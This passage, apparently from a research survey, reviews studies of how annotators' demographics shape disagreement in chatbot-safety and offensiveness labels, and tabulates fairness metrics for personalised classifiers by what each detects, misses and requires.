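Annotators' disagreements follow demographic lines more closely on some tasks than on others. *GRASP* (Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues, 2023) measures this with a group association index, which divides the agreement among a group's members by their agreement with outsiders. A value of 1 means that members agree with outsiders as much as with each other. The paper's check for chance results is to shuffle the annotators' demographic profiles and recalculate the index.

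When 104 annotators in the United States judged the safety of chatbot conversations, an index compared how much the members of each group agreed with one another and with outsiders. A score of 1 means the two levels of agreement were equal. No age or gender group differed significantly from 1, and neither did white annotators as a whole, who scored 0.91. But white men scored 1.26, so they agreed with one another more than with outsiders, while white women scored 0.75, so they agreed with outsiders more. Comparing white annotators with everyone else would have missed both patterns.

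Region mattered more when about 4,300 annotators around the world judged how offensive social media posts were. The index was 1.31 for North America and 1.36 for sub-Saharan Africa. But on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, North Americans scored only 0.143 with one another and 0.110 with outsiders. Comparing regions could reveal some excluded opinions in such data but would miss the many disagreements within each region.

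Demographic differences sometimes appear only for certain comments. Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, analysed ratings of offensiveness and hate speech while allowing for each annotator's general strictness. No annotator characteristic had a clear effect by itself in either dataset. But in the offensiveness data, hateful words affected ratings more strongly the older the annotator was. So an accuracy gap between age groups might be small over all comments and larger among those containing hateful words.

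*When the Majority is Wrong* (2023) reports that members of a targeted group often disagree with the majority about whether a statement is offensive. *ModelCitizens* (2025) also found significant differences between members of targeted groups and outsiders, but outsiders gave higher toxicity ratings than members did to content about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women. For comments about a particular group, a developer could compare accuracy for users who belong to that group with accuracy for everyone else, which may reveal more than each group's average over all comments.

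### What each metric detects, misses and needs

In the table, "own labels" are the labels that users, or the annotators who stand in for them, gave individually.

| Metric | Detects | Misses | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean accuracy | Poor predictions overall | Who receives them | Own labels |
| Demographic parity of outputs | Outputs that are more common for one group | Whether users want the difference | Outputs and group membership |
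| Equalised odds | Groups with more missed or wrongly hidden comments | Dissenters spread evenly across groups | Own labels and group membership |
| Accuracy gap between demographic groups | Less accurate service to a group; excluded opinions if dissent is concentrated there | Dissenters spread evenly across groups | Own labels and group membership |
| Individual fairness | Different treatment of similar users | Identical treatment of users who disagree | A distance between users for each comment |
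| Opinion exclusion by disagreement rate | Less accurate service to people who often reject the majority label | Harm to demographic groups; levelling down | Many own labels per user and a majority label for each comment |
| Standard deviation, coefficient of variation, Gini | Unequal accuracy between any users | Who is served badly; very small minorities; levelling down | Many own labels per user |
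| Slope | Accuracy that falls as preferences become rarer | Inequality unrelated to rarity; levelling down | Many own labels per user and other people's choices on the same items |
| Accuracy for the worst-served users | Very poor service to a few people | Losses to everyone else | Enough own labels per user to rule out chance |
| No-harm condition | Groups that would do better with the generic model | Opinions that the generic model already excludes; losses within a group | A generic model, own labels and large groups |
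| Envy-freeness | Groups that would do better with another group's predictions | Poor service that all groups share | The personalised model's predictions for each group under every other group's label |
| Pareto improvement | A change that helps some groups and harms none | Which system is better when each has losers; inequality that remains | Each group's accuracy under both systems |
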